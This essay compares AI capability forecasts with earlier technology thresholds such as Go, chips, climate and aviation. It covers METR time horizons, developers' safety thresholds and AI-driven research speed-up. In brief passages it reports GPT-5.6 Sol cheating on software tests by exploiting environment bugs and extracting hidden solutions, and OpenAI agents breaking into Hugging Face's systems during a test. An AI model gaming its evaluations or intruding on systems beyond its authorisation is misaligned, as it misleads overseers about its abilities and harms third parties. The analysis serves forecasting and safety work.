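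Go players measure strength in ranks. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. On computer-go.info's conversion, a difference of one professional rank is worth a third of a stone, and a 9-dan professional is about 9 dan on the amateur scale.

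The table extrapolates the recent pace of progress to 9 dan from three starting points. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from games in which professionals or strong young players gave the programs large handicaps. The later figures come from the KGS Go server, where programs played people online.

| Date of forecast | Strength of the best programs | Recent pace | Reaches 9 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
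| 2008 | between 1 kyu and 1 dan | half a rank a year since 1997 | 2026 |
| 2011 | 5 dan | one rank a year | 2015 |
| end of 2014 | 6 dan | one rank in about three years | late 2023 |

Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake people in four years. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, judges that he was off by only one year. But the same extrapolation in 2014 would have given a much less accurate date, because progress had slowed since 2011.

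The experts of 2014 and 2015 disagreed by almost as much. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that it might take another ten years. In December 2014 *the new chess world champion* (2014) said humans still had "some breathing room at Go". Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Game-AI specialists at a gathering around that time agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

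### AlphaGo's two matches

Google DeepMind was already making that effort. Its program AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network picked out promising moves, so the search had fewer to examine, and the value network estimated who would win from a position. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on human games and then on games against itself.

The ratings below are on DeepMind's Elo scale for Go and are approximate.

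| | October 2015 | March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional and European champion | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional |
| Opponent's rating | 2,900 | 3,500 |
| Result for AlphaGo | won 5–0 | won 4–1 |
| AlphaGo's rating | 3,140 | 3,740 |

Fan also won two of five faster, informal games. The October version of AlphaGo would have had an expected score of about 11% against Lee, so a forecaster who knew just the first result had good reason to predict a Lee win. AlphaGo gained about 600 rating points in five months, roughly the difference between Fan's rating and Lee's.

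Ke Jie, not Lee, was the top-ranked player in 2016, with a rating of about 3,700 (World Economic Forum, 2017). AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017, and Grace (2020) chooses that year as the crossing date in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Three games are weak evidence of a higher rating, so she adds that a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the one that played Ke. The crossing date could be up to a year earlier, since the March 2016 version was already close to Ke's level.

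### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It classes a jump of at least ten years as moderate and one of at least a hundred as large. Its list of completed cases includes chess but not Go, so the calculation here applies its method to the Go ranks above.

Go programs were at 6 dan at the end of 2014. If they had gained one rank a year, they would have reached 9 dan at the end of 2017, and at the slower recent pace they would have reached it in late 2023. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, almost two years before the first date and almost eight before the second, so it was less than ten years early by either projection.

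Ratings based mostly on games between programs make the jump look larger. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, about 1,200 points below the October 2015 version of AlphaGo. DeepMind equated 230 points with one amateur rank, so AlphaGo was more than five ranks ahead. That is five years of progress at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one. But this scale also puts Fan four ranks above Crazy Stone, whereas the human ranks put him less than one rank above a 6-dan program. The human ranks are the better guide to the crossing date because it depends on strength against people.

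Brundage, writing the day before the match with Lee, argued that much of AlphaGo's apparent jump came from hardware and effort. Individuals, pairs or small university groups had written most earlier Go programs, whereas AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20. Its largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was rated about 2,180, which was 250 points above Crazy Stone, a program that used slightly fewer processors and no graphics chips. On that comparison, extra hardware accounts for four fifths of the largest version's lead over Crazy Stone.

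Brundage also extended the relationship between graphics chips and rating to the longer thinking time of the Lee match. He found that more hardware and thinking time alone might raise the October version's rating to about 3,500, Lee's level. Rival programs that used neural networks were improving as well. Facebook's darkfmcts3 gained two to three ranks in a few months, and in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS.

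Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI abilities could increase abruptly, drew the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he grants that AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology, but argues that it still broke the trend in Go performance because its technical forerunners would not have formed a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

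Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's strength than it first appears. Adding a second graphics chip raised its rating from about 2,180 to 2,740, so the single chip had been limiting the rest of the machine. With just two chips, AlphaGo was 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone. If each doubling of computation added 100 points, an older program would have needed 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times the computation, to close its 1,200-point gap with the October version, and probably more because the gains from each doubling shrink. The AlphaGo that beat Ke in 2017 ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips and was far stronger than the version that had needed a large cluster to beat Fan.

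AlphaGo was two to eight years ahead of the trend in published Go programs. Hardware helped, but only because neural networks could make good use of it. The size of DeepMind's team helps explain why the jump took only months. Brundage is right that the old trend described small teams on modest computers. Nobody had drawn a trend adjusted for money and staff, which might have given an earlier date.

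Chess forecasters could rely on faster computers to keep strengthening the same basic method for decades. In Go, the pace of improvement changed when programmers adopted tree search in 2006 and again when they added neural networks from late 2014. To predict accurately when Go programs would overtake the human champions, a forecaster would have needed to know that the second change was coming, and could not have learned that from past ratings.

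### After the crossing

Persuasion's *our deep blue moment* recounts that Kasparov resigned the last game against Deep Blue shortly after four in the afternoon on 11 May 1997. The exact year in which programs became stronger overall remains debatable, but it was clear who had won each match because the matches had fixed rules and public results.

The wins also changed little outside the games. Deep Blue could only play chess, and IBM retired it after the match. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that a chess app on his phone now plays at grandmaster level. According to *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, more people play chess than ever before. Professional Go players now train by studying positions and openings with programs, but they still play tournaments against each other.

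## AI capability thresholds that were given dates

Elo ratings let forecasters compare chess programs with champions long before the programs won. Forecasters of general AI had no such scale, so for decades they extended the trend in computing power and used the human brain as the threshold. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil, whose prediction for chess was off by only a year, has predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation training an AI system that could transform the economy would take. She estimated a 50% chance that someone could afford to train one by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

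These forecasts were weaker on the threshold than on the hardware trend. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of ten trillion operations a second by 2002, years ahead of his date, but nobody had a program that could make them think like a person. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by several factors of ten, and each factor of ten moves the forecast date by 3.3 doubling times.

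### Measuring the length of tasks

AI forecasters can now track what models can do over time with a measure called the time horizon. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

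METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each one. The AI model then attempts every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

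odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the odds are even.

The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, falls gradually as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its first measured horizons as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success drop from 4:1 to 1:1 over 3.4 doublings of task length, so each doubling cuts them by about a third.

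The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, since models usually finish much faster than people. It is based on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results a computer can usually score, whereas real jobs involve colleagues, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier work. The people who set the times were new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

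### Dating a month of work

Kwa's team chose a work-month, 167 hours, as a threshold. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The number of doublings left was

log2(167 × 60/320) = log2(31.3) = 4.97

METR's release gave three doubling times, depending on when the fitted trend began. The table counts from late November 2025. Its last column adds the 3.4 doublings between Opus 4.5's two horizons, assuming both horizons grow at the same pace, as METR has found so far.

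| Models since | Doubling time | Work-month at 50% success | Work-month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | May 2030 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast date for 50% success by 17 months. Requiring 80% success instead moves the date by 10 to 22 months, so a forecast that omits the success rate barely specifies a date.

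Kwa's team had put the crossing between late 2028 and early 2031, later than any of the dates in the 50% column. The best model they tested in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. At seven months per doubling, reaching 167 hours would take 4.3 years, until mid-2029. By November the longest horizon had grown more than fivefold, a doubling time of under four months. Even at the old rate, extrapolating from Opus 4.5 would therefore have brought the date forward by almost a year.

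It was reasonable not to rely on the fastest slope. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January release, linked the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, and the post predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027.

The next measurements gave no sign of that. At the start of April 2026, the three trends implied horizons of about 14.5, 10.5 and 8.4 hours. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March.

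In March 2026 METR also fixed a mistake in the regularisation, a term in the fit that keeps the curve from becoming too steep. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut makes the dates in the table later by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months. The slopes barely changed. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

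### A threshold above the top of the scale

METR can't currently measure a horizon of 167 hours, or one work-month. It warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and 16 hours is 3.4 doublings short of that threshold. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, a month after the set's release.

The uncertainty was large even below the ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 11 months at the fastest pace. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper bound.

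It is unclear whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed the 167-hour threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treats those runs. If the higher figure is right, a model had passed the threshold by June 2026, eight months before the earliest date in the table. If the horizon is 11.3 hours, almost four doublings remained. METR trusts neither value, and only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

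*How to game the METR plot* argues that the smooth trend partly reflects the method. According to the post, because METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the straight line on a logarithmic chart. This is a good reason to distrust the smoothness, especially where there are few long tasks, but it doesn't explain why models kept solving longer tasks.

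A more damaging objection for forecasters is that a month on METR's scale may not be a month of real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Naam's evidence doesn't change the table's dates for benchmark tasks, but those dates are probably too early for predicting when AI will replace a month of an employee's work.

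### What counts as a dangerous capability

AI developers' safety frameworks also name capability thresholds and specify stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI (2025) first applied the current version of its Preparedness Framework to the models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The main thresholds, simplified, are as follows.

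| Threshold | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | a model can meaningfully help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | a model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | a model can, with no human directing it step by step, discover security holes nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems |
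| Anthropic, CB-1 | a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | a model can significantly help capable groups make novel weapons that could do far more damage |
| Anthropic, research speed-up | AI helps the company make two years of progress in one |

Only the speed-up threshold is a level of a measured quantity. For the other thresholds, the developer runs many tests, asks experts and judges whether the results fit the description. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review this judgment and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), but no outside body has to agree.

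Developers often act before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The date of such a precaution shows when tests could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. The ability itself may arrive later, and its arrival may never have a clear date.

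### OpenAI's advance notices

OpenAI has announced several times that a threshold was close.

| Notice | Declaration | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: upcoming models will reach High in biology | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 4 weeks | precaution |
| December 2025: OpenAI will plan as though each new model could reach High in cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 8 weeks | precaution |
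| August 2026: Astra may reach Critical in cyber | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | under 4 weeks | further tests |

All three forecasts came true, but they were easy to get right. They had no dates, so they couldn't be wrong about timing. OpenAI could see how its unreleased models were performing, and it also decided whether they had reached the threshold. In the first two cases, it could declare the threshold reached if there was enough doubt to justify caution. For ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

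The December 2025 cyber notice was also loosely worded, since it was about what each new model "could" do. GPT-5.2-Codex came out about a week later and did not reach High, which is compatible with that wording.

The Astra case is better evidence because OpenAI moved from suspicion to a definite finding. In early August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it. This was about seven months after the company first treated a model as High.

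These notices gave OpenAI's staff and users some time to prepare, but a few weeks is very short by the standards of the semiconductor roadmap. Later notices may not refer to the same thresholds either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was already revising the framework in August. (In the breach, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.)

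### Anthropic's twofold speed-up

Anthropic's threshold for research speed looks easier to date because it contains a number. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the rule. The company must observe or expect as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.)

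Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra, who now works at METR, shows why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through more training computation and through better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must make up the whole difference. Writing c and a for the two original growth rates, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

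(2(c + a) − c)/a = 2 + c/a

Her estimate of 2.5 to 3 implies that c is between 0.5a and a. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments, so it grows with the square root of each. To reach her estimate by itself, labour would have to become 6 to 9 times as effective. She widens this range to 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, then settles on roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

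Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the number comes from informal polls, and METR treats it as very weak evidence. The choice of which quantity the trend tracks also matters a lot, since a threshold of doubled productivity would have been crossed much sooner if the staff reports were even roughly right.

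METR already doubted Anthropic's assessments in May 2026, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and granted that it might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought they probably had not.

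The estimates kept rising during the autumn. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists estimates of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 from the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR's report of 5 November. METR's figure was higher than Haiku's because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Its figure of 1.9 compares growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3, so the threshold of two is well inside both ranges.

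According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the total pace was 1.9 times the baseline, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the baseline. But the rule doesn't require AI to cause the whole doubling. METR also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the speed-up look too large.

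On 2 November Anthropic wrote in its draft share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra, who had not worked on METR's report, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

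The declared crossing is therefore a forecast. Allowing expectations to count makes sense for safety, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research has happened. But it makes the date's accuracy hard to judge, and outsiders can't examine the forecasts behind it. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

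### How outside forecasters did

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, applied time horizons to cyberattacks. Late in 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to under five months. A threshold five doublings away would have been more than three years off on the first estimate and about two years off on the second. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, so the institute had underestimated the pace of progress, as Kwa's team had with software tasks.

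Forecasts of the research speed-up were also too low. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above his forecast, although the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, matches the top of his.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated how fast AI would advance in 2025. Early in 2026, two of its authors graded its predictions for that year and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the forecast pace. In the scenario, AI systems outperform the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, they would do so after 35 months, in about March 2028.

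METR's November report makes the *AI 2027* scenario's forecast of research speed look more accurate. In the scenario, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. By Cotra's conversion, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, so Anthropic may have come close to that level in October 2026. This fits thezvi's judgement that reality is now several months ahead of the scenario.

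Naam reaches the opposite conclusion about the same scenario because he measures the length of real tasks inside OpenAI and finds that it is growing much more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. Both conclusions can be right, because benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI still struggles with long, messy assignments. METR found that people at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant rather than leaving whole projects to it. The scenario's later dates depend on AI doing such projects alone, so Naam's measure is more relevant to those dates.

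Cotra has since given a much earlier date. She writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, or by November 2027. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

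### New limits and a new scale

Developers have started to slow some of their work as these thresholds approach. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. On 30 November Anthropic announced an extra six weeks of preparation before the main training of each new model, an arrangement it will review in January. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that the company did not attribute the delay to any incident of its own. At a doubling time of 89 days, six weeks covers about half a doubling.

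On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of eight means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and it has fallen quite smoothly as developers have used more computation. A perplexity threshold would therefore be easier to date than the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

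The measure has serious gaps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the values hard to compare between laboratories and acknowledges that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from text in its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Even with a common test text, regulators would need to work out which level of perplexity corresponds to a dangerous ability.

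## What the AI thresholds share with the earlier cases and what they lack

The table compares the earlier cases with three AI thresholds: completing a month-long task on METR's scale, reaching a dangerous ability named in a developer's safety framework, and doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

| Case | Same unit | Theory | Fixed beforehand | Readable nearby | Clear crossing | Steady inputs | Forecast changes behaviour | Speeds its own growth |
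|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a 1,024-bit number | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | slightly | no |
| Chip generations | at first | partly | at first | yes | yes | yes | yes | slightly |
| 1.5 °C of warming | yes | yes | yes | yes | years late | yes | slightly | slightly |
| Supersonic airline fleets | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Weekly airliner crashes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | traffic only | yes | no |
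| Chicago Pile-1 | yes | yes | yes | very well | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess champion | yes | partly | yes | yes | in a match | yes | no | no |
| Go champion | yes | partly | yes | roughly | in a match | no | no | slightly |
| AI: month-long tasks | yes | no | yes | no | no | so far | yes | partly |
| AI: dangerous abilities | no | no | partly | partly | no | so far | yes | partly |
| AI: doubled pace of progress | partly | no | partly | partly | no | so far | yes | yes |

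"Same unit" means the threshold is a level of the trend quantity, and "theory" means a theory connects the threshold to that quantity. "Readable nearby" means the measurement still works close to the threshold. "Steady inputs" means the inputs that drove the trend, such as money or effort, continued. The entries are judgements, and several could reasonably be judged differently.

### Units, theory and definitions

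A work-month of 167 hours is a level of the time horizon, just as 1.5 °C is a level of warming. Most thresholds in safety frameworks instead describe what a model could help someone do, such as make a known biological weapon. These thresholds most resemble the supersonic fleets, which forecasters expected because of a trend in speed, although airlines chose aircraft on cost. Anthropic's threshold is closer to METR's work-month threshold, because growth in benchmark scores gives an estimate of the pace of progress, though only for the kinds of progress that benchmarks cover.

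A threshold measured in a different unit from the trend can be crossed abruptly even while the trend stays smooth. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps and the attacker must succeed at every one. A model that completes each step 80% of the time gets through in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it gets through in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. In a passage reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After six years it would be 73, and after seven, 219. Most people would notice nothing for six years and then a large change in the seventh, even though the growth rate stayed constant.

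No theory links a particular task length or perplexity to a particular dangerous ability. In this respect, the AI trends are most like the curve of vehicle speeds, which was only a list of records. Even that curve had one threshold set by physics, the speed a satellite needs to stay in orbit.

AI developers wrote most of their thresholds before any model reached them, but they can revise those thresholds, and they decide when a model has reached one. Chip makers had similar freedom with node names but a simpler incentive, because a smaller number helped sell chips. An AI developer that declares a threshold reached has to add safeguards, which is a reason to declare late, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have several times declared early as a precaution. It is therefore hard to tell whether the declared dates are biased early or late.

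### Measuring the last stretch

METR's scale becomes unreliable 3.4 doublings short of a work-month. Chicago Pile-1's readings, by contrast, changed most over the last few layers. Computer Go is a closer comparison because its early ratings were rough, coming from games with large handicaps. But a Go programmer could always find a stronger opponent, whereas METR can only time a month-long task by having a skilled person work on it for a month.

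The 1.5 °C warming limit is the closest precedent for judging when an AI threshold has been crossed. A 20-year average temperature confirms the crossing a decade late, so climate scientists use forecasts for the years that haven't happened yet. Anthropic likewise relied on expected progress when it declared its threshold met. Later temperature readings will eventually settle the climate date, but nobody can rerun 2026 at Anthropic without AI to find out how fast research would have gone.

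### What keeps the trend going

Computation and spending have kept growing in AI, so it resembles the chip industry more than factoring, where effort declined after the prizes ended. That could change quickly, because the trend depends on people approving ever larger budgets. Congress, for example, stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971.

Competing AI developers can treat a forecast trend as a pace to beat, as chip makers did with the roadmap. Developers also respond to approaching thresholds with safeguards and delays, so the closest earlier case is the warning that airliners would crash weekly. But better terrain warnings reduced the number of crashes, which was the quantity being forecast. Most AI safeguards restrict who can use an ability but don't remove it, so they can make crossing a threshold less dangerous without postponing it.

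Of the earlier cases, only the reactor had strong feedback from its own output. Warming releases a little extra CO2 from permafrost, and AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, but neither effect changed the date much or extended beyond its own field. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic makes AI more like the reactor than like any of the other cases.

### How well a date could hold

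Fast growth is the best reason to think that AI thresholds can be dated. If task length doubles every four months, misplacing a threshold by a factor of ten shifts its date by about 13 months. When aircraft speeds were doubling roughly every ten years, the same mistake would have shifted a date by 33 years. A forecaster who suspects that a month-long task on METR's measure represents only three days of an employee's work can raise the threshold tenfold, which makes the forecast date only about a year later. The growth in task length has also been regular for years, as has the fall in perplexity, and developers can plan their spending to keep both trends going.

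The date is open to doubt even if this arithmetic is right, because nobody knows whether the ability to design a novel weapon corresponds to tasks that take a week, tasks that take a century, or no particular length. Going from a working week to a century of work is a factor of about 5,000, or 12 doublings. That would take only four years at the present pace, but the pace would have to hold for all 12. Developers also judge most of the threshold crossings themselves, after seeing the results, so nobody can score the forecast cleanly.

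AI that speeds up AI research would make each doubling take less time than the last, while rising costs or harder problems would make each one take longer. The table starts with a four-month doubling and changes the length of each later one by 10%.

| Doublings left | Each 10% shorter | No change | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
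| 20 | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |

A bend of this size barely changes the estimated date of a threshold five doublings away, but it spreads the date of one twenty doublings away over 16 years. The sums in the second column never pass 40 months, however many doublings remain, because the doubling times keep shrinking. Stine's speed curve reached infinity in 1982 for the same reason. The optimists therefore have a good case for dating thresholds that are close and measured in the same unit as the trend, but most of the abilities in safety frameworks don't meet both conditions.

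Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along an accelerating curve, a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. About a decade before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel completed the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for forty years.

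### The aviation plateau

Several writers have directly compared AI with one of the earlier cases. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, chose aviation in a talk to designers, *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014). He imagined a Boeing engineer in 1965 who had seen airliners go from 170 km/h in his childhood to nearly 1,000 km/h, and whose colleagues were already designing a supersonic one. The engineer would have expected routine supersonic travel and bases on the Moon by 2014. Instead, he would have found the Boeing 787, which looks much like the 707 and flies slightly slower.

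Cegłowski gave three reasons why aircraft speeds levelled off: each increase cost more than the one before, the public objected to sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer, and the existing aircraft were good enough. He expected computing to level off in the same way and predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014. He also ridiculed fears of superintelligent AI, arguing that people who did serious work in the field found progress "slow and linear".

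Cegłowski's account of aviation is sound, and it is a fair warning against predicting the future from a prototype. It fits processors less well, because heat, not lack of demand, had stopped clock speeds from rising. He thought Intel could probably build a 20 GHz chip but had no reason to, as with Boeing and a Mach 3 airliner.

The remark about slow and linear progress was wrong about the next decade, as METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The "good enough" argument is also weaker for AI than for airliners. Each increase in an airliner's speed saves passengers less time than the one before, but a model that can work alone for a week can take on assignments that are beyond one limited to a day. Customers may still decide that cheaper models are good enough for most purposes, in which case the trend in what people use would level off.

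That would do little to delay a dangerous ability. Airlines never bought supersonic fleets, but a military aircraft cruised above Mach 3 by 1966, and Concorde needed the support of only two governments. Crossing a capability threshold is more like those events than like selling a fleet, because one developer can do it with one model. Public objection is the part of Cegłowski's analogy that best applies to AI. Governments banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, and they could restrict AI training after a serious accident.

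### A Moore's law for AI agents

When METR (2025) announced its results on task length, it called the trend "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'". AI Digest used the phrase in the title of its illustrated explainer, *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, updated in March 2026. The explainer compares the 30-second coding tasks that ChatGPT could do on its release in 2022 with the tasks of over 14 hours that models could do by 2026, and gives a doubling time of seven months.

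The seven-month doubling time is for the whole series from 2019, and growth since ChatGPT's release has been faster. Going from 30 seconds to 14 hours is 10.7 doublings in about 40 months, so the doubling time over that period was under four months. At seven months per doubling, models would have reached only 26-minute tasks. A reader who applies the seven-month rate from the 14-hour figure onward is unknowingly assuming a sharp slowdown.

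Moore also had to change his doubling time, but he did so by separating the causes of past growth and removing the one he expected to run out. The forum post predicting slower growth in task length in 2026 used a similar approach, but the next measurements did not support the prediction. Because there is no reliable way to separate the temporary part of the growth from the rest, METR's trend is closer to Brent's line for factoring records than to Moore's 1975 revision.

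The comparison works better for investment. Commenting on Nuño Sempere's forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader wrote that OpenAI had noticed language models improving with scale according to a regular law, and built GPT-3, a bigger model, to see whether the law would continue to hold. Chip makers also spent money on the assumption that a trend would continue. But they shared a published roadmap, while AI developers mostly keep their plans private, so outside forecasters have no list of unsolved problems to consult.

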